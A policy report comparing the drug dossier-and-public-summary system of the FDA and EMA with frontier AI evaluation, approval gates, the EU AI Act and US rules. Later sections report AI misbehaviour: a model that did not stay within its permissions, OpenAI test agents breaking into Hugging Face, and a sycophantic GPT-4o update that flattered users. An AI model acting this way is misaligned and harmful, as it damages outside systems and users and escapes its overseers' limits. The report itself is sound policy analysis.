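# Where the drug-dossier model breaks down for frontier AI evaluation

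## How drug regulators use a full dossier and publish a summary

A public authority must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States or the European Union. The company runs the trials and submits the results to the agency in a very large, confidential file. Agency staff check the file and decide whether to approve the medicine. The agency then publishes its own account of the evidence, leaving out trade secrets and other confidential information. In recent years, many researchers, campaigners, officials and company executives have proposed the same arrangement for artificial intelligence, especially for frontier models, which are the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

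A drug company gives the regulator its full body of evidence, called the dossier, while anyone can read a shorter document, called the public summary. This report calls that arrangement a dossier-and-summary split. Whether it would work for AI depends on details of drug regulation that the comparison usually leaves out. The two agencies that matter most here are the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

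### From the first trial to the decision

Section 355 of title 21 of the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New drugs*, bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect for it. A company that wants to sell a new drug must therefore first persuade the FDA to approve it. The company that prepares and submits the dossier is called the sponsor.

Testing begins years before the application. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe the usual sequence of animal tests, Phase I trials for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials for safety and efficacy in patients. The sponsor must register the molecule with the FDA before testing it on people, so the agency knows that a trial is under way and learns its results at roughly the same time as the sponsor. This makes it hard for an unfavourable trial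 to go unnoticed. However, Carpenter and Ezell note that a sponsor may have access to parts of its Phase III records that the regulator does not.

eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, the government's online text of the rule for new drug applications, requires a summary, five or six technical sections, tabulations of patient data, case report forms, samples and proposed labelling. The sponsor must report every investigation of the drug that it sponsored and any other pertinent information it obtained from any source, including foreign data and unpublished papers. It must also include controlled trials that it stopped or never finished, each with its protocol and a brief description of the results. The requirements are this broad because a sponsor free to choose which trials to report would choose those with favourable results.

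The US file also includes data on individual patients. The sponsor tabulates each patient's data from the well-controlled trials and the earliest human studies, unless the agency agrees in advance that it doesn't need them. The FDA ordinarily also receives the case report form, which is the trial site's record of a participant, for everyone who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event. This includes patients on placebo and cases where no one believes the drug was to blame. FDA statisticians can then redo the sponsor's analyses and run others that the sponsor did not think of or chose not to run. Not all drug regulators routinely do this. The EMA has traditionally worked from the sponsor's study reports, and only in 2022 did it start a pilot in which it analyses raw patient data itself.

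The FDA can test the product as well as review the paperwork. When the FDA asks, the sponsor sends samples, generally to two or more agency laboratories, in amounts large enough to run each test in the application three times.

FDA reviewers divide the dossier by discipline, such as clinical, statistical, clinical pharmacology and product quality, and those in each discipline write their own review. A summary review then gathers the conclusions. If the FDA approves the drug, it issues an approval letter with a label, the official text on who should take the drug, at what dose and with what warnings. The sponsor drafts the label and must tie each statement in it to the supporting data, and the sponsor and the FDA agree on the final wording. In the EU, assessors from two national agencies lead the evaluation, an EMA committee of national experts adopts an opinion, and the European Commission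 makes the binding decision.

### Who writes the documents and what the public may see

| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Application (the dossier) | Sponsor | Regulator, in confidence |
| Summary inside the application | Sponsor | Regulator; its outside advisers if it wishes |
| Label | Sponsor drafts, regulator agrees the text | Everyone |
| Discipline reviews and summary review (US) | FDA staff | Everyone after approval, less confidential passages |
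| Public assessment report (EU) | EMA, from its committee's assessment | Everyone after the decision, less confidential passages |

The statute calls the published US documents an action package. Govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires the FDA to post the package within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. For other approvals, the 30 days start only with the third freedom-of-information request. The FDA must publish the summary review within 48 hours of approval, unless passages must be removed first. The summary review must record critical issues and disagreements, both with the sponsor and within the review team, and explain how the agency resolved them. Neither the reviewer nor management may alter a scientific review once it is final. Outsiders can therefore sometimes read the objections of FDA scientists whom the agency overruled.

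The FDA's duty to publish does not authorize it to disclose trade secrets, confidential commercial or financial information, or anything else exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) is more specific about biologics, the class of medicines that includes antibodies. Manufacturing methods, production and sales figures, and quantitative formulas normally remain confidential, and the agency removes anything that would identify a patient or doctor from adverse-reaction reports.

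The FDA's disclosure rule for biologics allows disclosure of much more than a summary. Once the agency has issued a licence, "all safety and effectiveness data and information" in the file, including all animal and human studies, become available for disclosure unless someone shows extraordinary circumstances. But outsiders still have to request the material, and what the FDA posts without a request is mostly its own staff's reviews.

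Before approval, the FDA keeps almost everything about an application confidential. It will not even confirm that an application exists unless that is already public, and even then it may release at most a summary of selected data, for instance for an open advisory committee meeting. The rule for ordinary drugs had the same wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), and *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025), from the US consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), still treats it as an obstacle. The report's table of reforms includes releasing the letters in which the FDA rejects an application, which CSPI thinks may require new legislation. The FDA began publishing many of these letters with redactions in 2025, but they contain much less information than a package of reviews.

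EU disclosure rules treat approvals and refusals more alike. Regulation 726/2004 requires the EMA to publish its committee's assessment report, minus commercially confidential information, and to include a summary that lay readers can understand. It also requires public access to information about refusals and the reasons for them.

Agencies may not meet such duties promptly. In its *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures to Disclose New Drug Application Approval*, Public Citizen complained to Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, about delays in releasing approval packages, including those for later changes to drugs already on sale.

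### Lecanemab in the United States and Europe

Lecanemab, which Eisai sells as Leqembi, is an antibody that clears amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its main danger is brain swelling and small bleeds, which are visible on scans and are called amyloid-related imaging abnormalities, or ARIA. Most cases cause no symptoms, but a few are fatal. People with two copies of the ApoE ε4 gene variant run the highest risk. American and European regulators reviewed results from the same main trial and at first reached opposite conclusions.

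Erten-Lyons (2023), in *Clinical Review*, gives 14 December 2021 as the date of submission to the FDA. For about a year after that, outsiders could read journal articles, trial registry entries and Eisai's own announcements, but nothing from the FDA's file.

The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval on 6 January 2023. The agency based its decision on a reduction in amyloid plaques, as Buracchio (2023) told its outside advisers later that year in *Introductory Comments*. Plaque reduction is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The sponsor had to follow the approval with a trial of clinical benefit.

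The agency's own reasoning became public with the approval. Deniz Erten-Lyons, the physician who signed the clinical review, completed it the day before the decision. It is more than 200 pages long and nearly all about safety, with nearly forty pages on ARIA alone. The appendices describe individual participants who died or fell seriously ill, and one table shows how long patients had taken the drug, calculated by the FDA division's own method. The review recommends approval "if efficacy is demonstrated" and the benefits outweigh the risks. Other reviewers were responsible for assessing efficacy. For the larger trial, Study 301, the review lists deaths and serious events without showing which patients had received lecanemab, although *The New England Journal of Medicine* had already published that trial's main results in November 2022.

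Eisai submitted the final report of Study 301 on the day of the accelerated approval. This time outsiders could read a good deal before the decision, because the FDA took the application to an advisory committee on 9 June 2023. Eisai set out its case in the *Lecanemab PCNS Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), 107 pages marked for public release, and the FDA showed its own slides. According to Alzforum's *FDA Grants Traditional Approval to Leqembi*, the committee voted unanimously in favour, and its chief concern was safety. On 6 July the FDA converted the approval to a traditional one, saying in its announcement that the trial had verified a clinical benefit.

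FDA's *Approval Package* (2023) for that decision contains the approval letter, the label, the summary review and the clinical, statistical, pharmacology and product-quality reviews. It also lists the further evidence that FDA requires from Eisai. The company must follow treated patients through a registry, with interim reports every six months from October 2025 to October 2034 and a final report in January 2036. It must also run a cohort study using insurance claims or health records, and supply trial data on people with two copies of the gene variant. The package opens with a correction letter dated 22 August 2023, so the current file went online at least 47 days after approval.

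The label carries a boxed warning about ARIA, the most prominent type of warning on US drug labels. The label has since changed, and Eisai's *Full Prescribing Information* (2025) is a revision from August of that year. Eisai needed another approval to offer a new starting dose by autoinjector. The FDA granted it in 2026, again with "agreed-upon labeling".

In Europe, the EMA's committee recommended refusal in July 2024. It judged that the delay in cognitive decline did not outweigh the risk of serious side effects, especially ARIA, and the EMA immediately published a short explanation. Eisai asked for a re-examination, which is every applicant's right, and the committee appointed a new lead assessor, as it does for all re-examinations. In November 2024 the committee recommended approval for a narrower group, people with one or no copies of ApoE ε4. The Commission then asked it to consider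 newer safety information, and the committee stood by its opinion. The Commission authorised the drug on 15 April 2025, so the committee's initial refusal never became a Commission decision. Eisai (2025) noted in its release that the medicine is subject to additional monitoring, an EU status that invites reports of side effects. The EMA published its full public assessment report after the authorisation. Australia's regulator has since published the same type of report, TGA's *AusPAR* (2025).

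The FDA and the EU disagreed about how much risk to accept. The FDA let doctors decide whether to treat patients with two copies of the gene variant and required a boxed warning, while the EU excluded those patients. A reader with both sets of documents can follow the disagreement because each regulator wrote down its own reasons, but could not have done so from Eisai's briefing document alone.

### How the comparison entered AI policy

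AI has similar documents, though their legal standing is weaker. The developer, the company that trains a frontier model, corresponds to the sponsor, and the dangerous-capability evaluation corresponds to the safety trial. This evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Developers commonly publish a system card when they release a model, describing its capabilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also give a safety file, called a Model Report, to the European AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models. The developer writes both documents, of which the Model Report is closest to a dossier and the system card is closest to a public summary.

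The idea of an "FDA for AI" is older than any of these documents. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the US research organisation AI Now Institute, traces it to 2017 and quotes Andrew Tutt, a lawyer who compared black-box algorithms to complex drugs, whose workings nobody fully understands. The idea reached a wide audience in May 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" (quoted in Carpenter and Ezell). At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for an agency to license the most capable systems, dangerous-capability tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts.

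The most detailed early proposal was the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts. It was modelled more on the FDA's rules for Class III medical devices, the highest risk class, than on its rules for drugs. It recommended an approval gate, which would bar the release of a product until a regulator had reviewed the required tests and approved it. Merlin Stein, who wrote the report with Connor Dunlop, told Justin Hendrix in *An FDA for AI?* (2023) that the FDA puts the burden of proof on the developer and is "not just a transparency regime". Dunlop contrasted this with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had secured early access to models but then had to find the risks itself. *Safe before sale* acknowledged that compliance would be expensive, that regulators might rely too heavily on industry expertise, and that the FDA mostly assesses products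 for narrow uses, whereas these models have no single use.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, early opponents quoted by AI Now, called licensing "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". AI Now saw promise in making companies vet their systems before release, but worried that certification could become a box-ticking exercise, distract from agencies' existing powers, and give industry a chance to capture its regulator.

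Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on 6 May 2026 that the administration was studying an executive order on vetting new AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that he wanted future systems that might create vulnerabilities "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

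### What the arrangement takes for granted

Hassett's phrase carries a lot of institutional machinery with it. For drugs, the split between dossier and summary depends on seven conditions:

- The regulator has the power to refuse, and a refusal keeps the product off the market.
- The product is identifiable, and patients receive the same thing that the sponsor tested.
- The regulator can check the tests, from patient records down to samples of the drug.
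- The secrets in the dossier are mainly commercial, so the public can do without them and still judge safety.
- The evidence lasts, because a molecule does not change after its trial.
- Doctors can measure the outcomes that matter, such as death, bleeding or loss of memory.
- The regulator, and not the sponsor, writes the public summary.

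## The power to refuse release

A drug company hands the FDA its full dossier because it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, which they define as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Because the definition requires both tests and a veto, it excludes a city's cap on the number of taxis, which involves no tests, and a rule that only makes companies report their test results, which gives the government no veto.

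People in AI policy often apply words such as licensing, vetting and pre-release review to arrangements weaker than approval regulation. Under notification, a developer sends the authority information and can release the model without waiting for a reply. Under voluntary review, the developer chooses whether to hand over the model, and can release it whatever the reviewers find. Under after-the-fact enforcement, the developer releases the model, and the authority can later fine the developer or make it withdraw the model. If the authority does nothing, the model can be released under all three arrangements but stays off the market under approval regulation.

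The FDA gained its power to refuse release in stages. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, traces this history from 1937, when a company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could go ahead. The thalidomide disaster led to the amendments of 1962, which gave the agency 180 days, required trials of effectiveness as well as safety, and barred companies from selling a new drug until the agency had approved it.

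### Why a veto makes companies test more

Suppose a developer would release a model once it is 80% confident that the model is safe enough, while a regulator would want 95%. Under notification, the developer stops testing at 80%, because each further test costs money and may reveal a problem. Under approval regulation, it must keep testing until it reaches 95%, or abandon the model if the remaining tests would cost more than the model is worth.

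Carpenter and Ezell take this argument from formal models that Carpenter and others have developed since 2004. The regulator's standard is probably higher than the firm's own, so firms test more than they otherwise would. They also follow the regulator's methods more closely, since a trial in the wrong form may not count. Most of the system's cost therefore comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

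The need for future approvals adds to the pressure. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, partly because of patents, so even a very profitable company depends on approvals it does not have yet. A good reputation with the agency can improve the company's chances of approval and shorten its wait. This pressure should carry over to AI rather well, because developers replace their leading models within months and would return to the same regulator far more often than drug companies do.

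A veto also makes it easier for the regulator to set rules for testing. An agency that needs a particular result to reach a decision has a reason to specify how companies should obtain it, and it can reject an application that ignores the specification.

Some evidence for the theory comes from what drug companies do after approval, when the FDA can no longer refuse release. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008 whose makers had promised the FDA further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments, or 31%, and had submitted another 8 for the agency's review. The delays may have other explanations, since some studies take longer than five years and patients have less reason to join a trial of a drug that their doctor can already prescribe. Still, companies were much slower than one would expect if a duty to test were enough by itself, even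 though the FDA could still take the drugs off the market.

The theory also depends on the regulator seeing the tests. In the model that Carpenter published with Michael Ting in 2007, the company starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, but every experiment is public. A company that can test in private and submit only the good results has an incentive to keep testing until something looks favourable. Drug law reduces this problem by making sponsors register a molecule before they give it to people. An AI developer can run an evaluation on its own computers without anyone outside knowing, and Carpenter and Ezell note that developers may not document some of their internal testing. A veto over AI models would need some equivalent of trial registration to affect developers the way the veto over drugs affects drug companies.

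### What a dossier is worth without a veto

A regulator that cannot refuse a product can still use a dossier. It can compare the company's predictions with later incidents, penalise false statements and decide where to start an investigation. It also sees the files of competing companies, which do not see each other's. Writing the dossier may also help, because staff sometimes discover that they cannot explain why a risk is acceptable.

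Without the power to refuse release, a regulator loses its best means of getting evidence that the company has not already produced. An FDA reviewer who finds a gap in an application can hold up the drug until the sponsor fills it. An official who finds the same gap in a notification can ask the company for the missing evidence, but by then the model may be earning money, and the company has little reason to hurry. Over time, such notifications are likely to describe the tests that the developer wanted to run anyway.

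The time a regulator has to review the file also matters. Eisai submitted its first lecanemab application in parts, and the FDA decided about eight months after receiving the last one. Under most AI rules now in force, officials receive the file at about the same time as customers receive the model.

### Where Europe and the United States stand

| Regime | What the authority receives | When | Can it stop a release? |
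|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Full dossier | Before sale | Yes, by withholding approval |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Not by withholding approval, but it can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| California's SB 53 | Risk summaries and incident reports | At intervals, and after incidents | No, but the state can seek fines |
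| US executive order of June 2026 | Access to the model | Before release, if the developer agrees | No |

The European Union comes closest to having a dossier. Its AI Act puts safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can meet those duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires a signatory to give the AI Office access to its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. The company can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would overturn that judgement and how the company decided to go ahead. It can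 leave out the test results and the description of the safeguards, so until the full report arrives, the AI Office may have the company's conclusion about a released model without most of the evidence for it.

An AI developer in the EU decides for itself whether to release a model, whereas a drug company has to wait for the government's answer. The developer must describe in its Model Report how it reached that decision and whether anyone outside the company had a say. Its general safety framework, which it must settle at least two weeks before release, must also explain the process, if any, by which input from governments affects such decisions.

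The EU's stronger powers apply after it receives the file. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in July, but *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) confirms that the power to fine these developers took effect on time. Under the Act's *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate", and the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company first. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine.

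The Commission can take a model off the market, and could keep one off if it acted early enough. But it has to establish that intervention is necessary, and the model remains on sale while it does so. In drug law, the burden of proof is on the sponsor, which has to persuade the FDA that its drug is safe and effective.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and describes supervision before then as very cooperative. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament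 and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if needed, removal from the market and fines. They also complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, which the EU has too little capacity to verify.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law that gives the state no power to refuse a model's release. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most heavily to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that publishes the report on time has met the duty to publish, even if the contents are alarming. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency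 Services a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They must report any critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

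At the federal level, the plan that Kevin Hassett compared to the FDA in May 2026 lost its compulsory elements before Donald Trump signed it. Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* that Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. According to Axios's source, some people involved wanted a mandatory framework. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises the administration, secured a voluntary one with a shorter testing window. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for a clause against licensing.

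*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order Trump signed on 2 June, directs officials to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies these models with the help of classified benchmarks. The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* pointed out that this wording rules out the "FDA for AI" some officials had discussed. Congress could still create one, since the clause only limits what officials can do under the order.

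The order also reverses what the government receives. The FDA gets the company's evidence and, on request, samples of the drug. Under the order, federal testers get the model, but the text includes no request for the developer's own test results. They would have at most 30 days to find problems that the developer may already know about.

It is harder to judge how voluntary the arrangement is in practice, since a developer that wants federal contracts may not feel free to decline. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it voluntary in form but stressed how much machinery it creates, including a pre-release review window that the government manages. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the review was truly voluntary as an open question.

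Publishing the framework might have settled the matter. Officials finished it by their 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

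By December the administration was putting more of its public effort into a separate accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had signed in late September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) noted that Trump called it morally binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable agreed on 3 December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and a committee of its board should meet to review compliance. Under this plan the auditor works for the company, and no one outside the company decides whether it can release a model.

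Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight and were now modelling the body on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Such a body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA by law, it can expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. If membership of the AI body is optional, a developer that dislikes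 a decision can leave and release its model anyway.

Six countries, including Canada and France, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits the companies to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

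### Refusals and accidents before release

Developers sometimes hold back a model themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), said the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. On the face of it this was a good outcome, because the company gave up a launch over its own test results without a regulator forcing it to.

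The decision triggered very little disclosure, however. A Model Report is due when a developer places a model on the market, and SB 53's public report is due when it deploys one, so neither rule requires a report on a model that the developer shelves. Under European drug law, by contrast, a company that withdraws an application before the EMA's committee has given its opinion must tell the agency why. The agency publishes the reasons and any assessment report, with confidential information removed, so other companies and researchers can learn from the failure. A rival developer whose model behaves like GPT-6.1 Astra would gain a good deal from knowing which tests exposed the problem and how badly the model did.

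Waiting until release can also be too late. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, investigated separately and counted about 1,200 agents in the evaluation, of which about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

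OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, and a US senator opened an inquiry. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, warned that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. OpenAI had not released the models under test, so requiring approval before release would not have prevented the break-in.

Because trials can injure people, drug law requires a check before they begin. A sponsor must normally wait 30 days after filing its plans before first giving a new drug to human subjects, and the FDA can put the trial on hold during that time. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether AI needs something similar, with approval required for large training runs or for some kinds of later modification. They point out that a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, whereas someone can steal and use an AI model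 that its developer never released.

The Hugging Face breach complicates their incentive argument, because a veto makes companies test more and in this case the damage came from a test. A regulator that demanded more evaluations of dangerous capabilities would also have to set conditions for running them safely, as drug regulators do for trials.

Current rules mostly require reports after the event. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's quarterly summaries cover risks from internal use, but the developer writes the assessment and does not need the state's permission to continue.

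### Arguments over a gate for AI

Salvador proposes a release gate modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It applies to any model whose planned training exceeds a high computing threshold. Before training starts, the developer must obtain an authorisation that covers the model's details, expected capabilities and security. While the regulator monitors training, it and the developer draw up requirements for release and experiments to show that the model meets each one. The developer then runs the experiments and the regulator checks them. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets the legal conditions for using the model and the safety measures that must continue after release.

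Salvador argues for approval regulation partly because competition tempts developers to skimp on safety, the public bears most of the risk while a few companies collect the rewards, and the companies know far more about their models than the government does. Salvador also argues that it would be practical. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they all follow roughly the same steps in developing one, so a regulator would have few applicants and obvious points at which to check them. Salvador lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the public supporters of approval regulation.

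The comparison with aviation is less reassuring than Salvador suggests. *Certified Safe* credits the FAA's process with remarkable success, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people on an aircraft type the FAA had certified. The agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The value of a power to refuse release depends on how thorough the checks are, and a certificate can give customers more confidence than those checks justify.

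Critics of a gate worry most about delay. The June executive order reflects a version of this concern, since it is meant to get capable models quickly to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that need to defend their systems. If approval takes six months, those defenders go without the model during that time, while attackers may have access to something comparable elsewhere. Regulators also have a well-known incentive to be too cautious, because the public blames an official who approves a harmful product, but people who would have benefited from a delayed one rarely know it.

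Approval need not be all or nothing, which partly answers the delay objection. The EU authorised lecanemab only for patients at lower risk, and an AI regulator could likewise approve a model for security teams before approving general release. The June order already allows for selected partners to get early access. Staged approval doesn't work if the developer posts the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download, because neither the developer nor the regulator can then control who uses the model. For models that run on the developer's own servers, though, the objection is mainly about how long the tests should take and who gets access in the meantime.

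Political misuse is a more serious worry. An administration with a veto could punish a company whose executives had criticised it, or demand changes to how a model answers political questions. The American framework has classified benchmarks, the NSA's director decides which models it covers, and by September the White House had still not published it. If the same officials could also refuse a release, a rejected developer would struggle to show that it had met the standard.

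Drug regulators limit this danger by publishing their standards and giving written reasons, and in the EU an applicant can demand a re-examination under a new lead assessor. An AI regulator would need similar protections from the start. It couldn't publish everything, because some test material would help attackers, so an independent court or panel would need access to the confidential part of a refusal. Without these protections, the objection seems right, and the power to refuse release could do more harm than the voluntary system it replaced.

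Some libertarian writers, as Carpenter and Ezell summarise them, doubt that a gate is needed because self-regulation, legal duties of care and lawsuits can deal with the harms. Carpenter and Ezell reply that many industries have approval regulation alongside these, so the question is which combination is right. Lawsuits also work best when the injured person can identify the cause and the company can afford to pay. Neither is certain after a biological attack in which a model played some part.

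A gate might also miss some developers. Foreign companies could release models from countries without one, and a domestic company could use an unapproved model internally, which Salvador counts among the plan's five main challenges. Carpenter and Ezell are somewhat more hopeful about detecting secret development, because training at this scale takes large data centres, and the firms that supply the computing power can notice it. A government with a big market can also refuse sales there whatever other countries do. But neither measure would stop someone abroad from downloading a foreign model with open weights.

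A regulator with a veto would still have to tell developers what they need to prove. Drug companies know before a trial begins roughly what result will satisfy the FDA, but AI developers have no equivalent. Two more of Salvador's five challenges are to write a specific and complete list of requirements for release and to develop reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. Salvador wants agencies, companies and researchers to start on both now, before any government adopts approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell also expect that regulators will have to learn from weaker rules first, and they stress that AI's poor fit with the drug model today does not make approval regulation impossible later.

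## What counts as the same product

A regulator that had decided what developers must prove would also need to know which product the proof covers. People who use a drug after approval get different batches from the ones tested in the trial. The trial results still apply to them because the manufacturer makes every batch to the same specification, so a new batch should act on the body as the tested one did. Later evidence also depends on this consistency. The registry of lecanemab patients will combine the records of people who started treatment years apart, which makes sense only if they all received the same antibody.

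Carpenter and Ezell list an identifiable regulated unit as one of the conditions that support approval regulation. For medicines, that unit is the molecule, more than the company that makes it. The law helps create this unit through categories such as the Investigational New Drug, a molecule registered for human trials. A regulator can then pool the experiences of thousands of patients because the product and their experiences are similar enough to compare.

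Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why AI may not meet this condition. People at every stage between the developer and the user can alter a model by training it further (fine-tuning) or by building it into other software. Both can change its risks, and it is unclear when an altered model becomes a new one that needs its own review. But a newly trained model with nearly the same design and data as an old one might not need a review at all. A regulator could have full information about the original model and never see the modified one. It would also struggle to use incident reports, since a report about one version is evidence about another only if the two are alike. The company that modifies a model may also lack the expertise, or the access to the original developer's information, to test the modified version properly.

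### What can change under one name

In one respect a model is easier to identify than a drug. Its weights are numbers in a file, so every copy can be identical, and anyone with two copies can check that they match. Makers of antibodies, which come from living cells, can't promise that two batches are identical. But people use the weights together with several other parts, and a developer can change any of them without changing the model's name.

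| Part | What it is | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Alter what the model can do and how it tends to behave |
| System prompt | Instructions the model receives before the user's first message | Alter its tone or what it agrees to do |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitors that block or flag dangerous requests | Let through answers that the model could already give |
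| Harness and tools | Software that gives the model memory, web access or the ability to run code | Let it finish longer tasks and act on other computers |
| Computing time per answer | How long the model may work before it replies | Let it solve harder problems |

Every part of an AI system except the weights can be changed without new training. A developer that runs the model on its own servers controls the weights and most of the safeguards, but business customers often write their own system prompts, build their own harnesses and choose how much computing time to pay for. A dossier that describes only the weights therefore leaves out much of what determines the risk.

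The EU's Code of Practice defines "model" broadly, so that one model can have many versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A developer assessing a risk must consider all the versions that together create that risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used, and advanced versions with few or no safeguards. The regulated unit is therefore closer to a product family than to a single drug molecule.

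### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the next year it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness without changing the name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new post-training, in which a developer adjusts the behaviour of a model already trained on large amounts of text. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

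In its April 2025 update, OpenAI combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users whether or not it is good for them. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

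Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the expert testers' unease.

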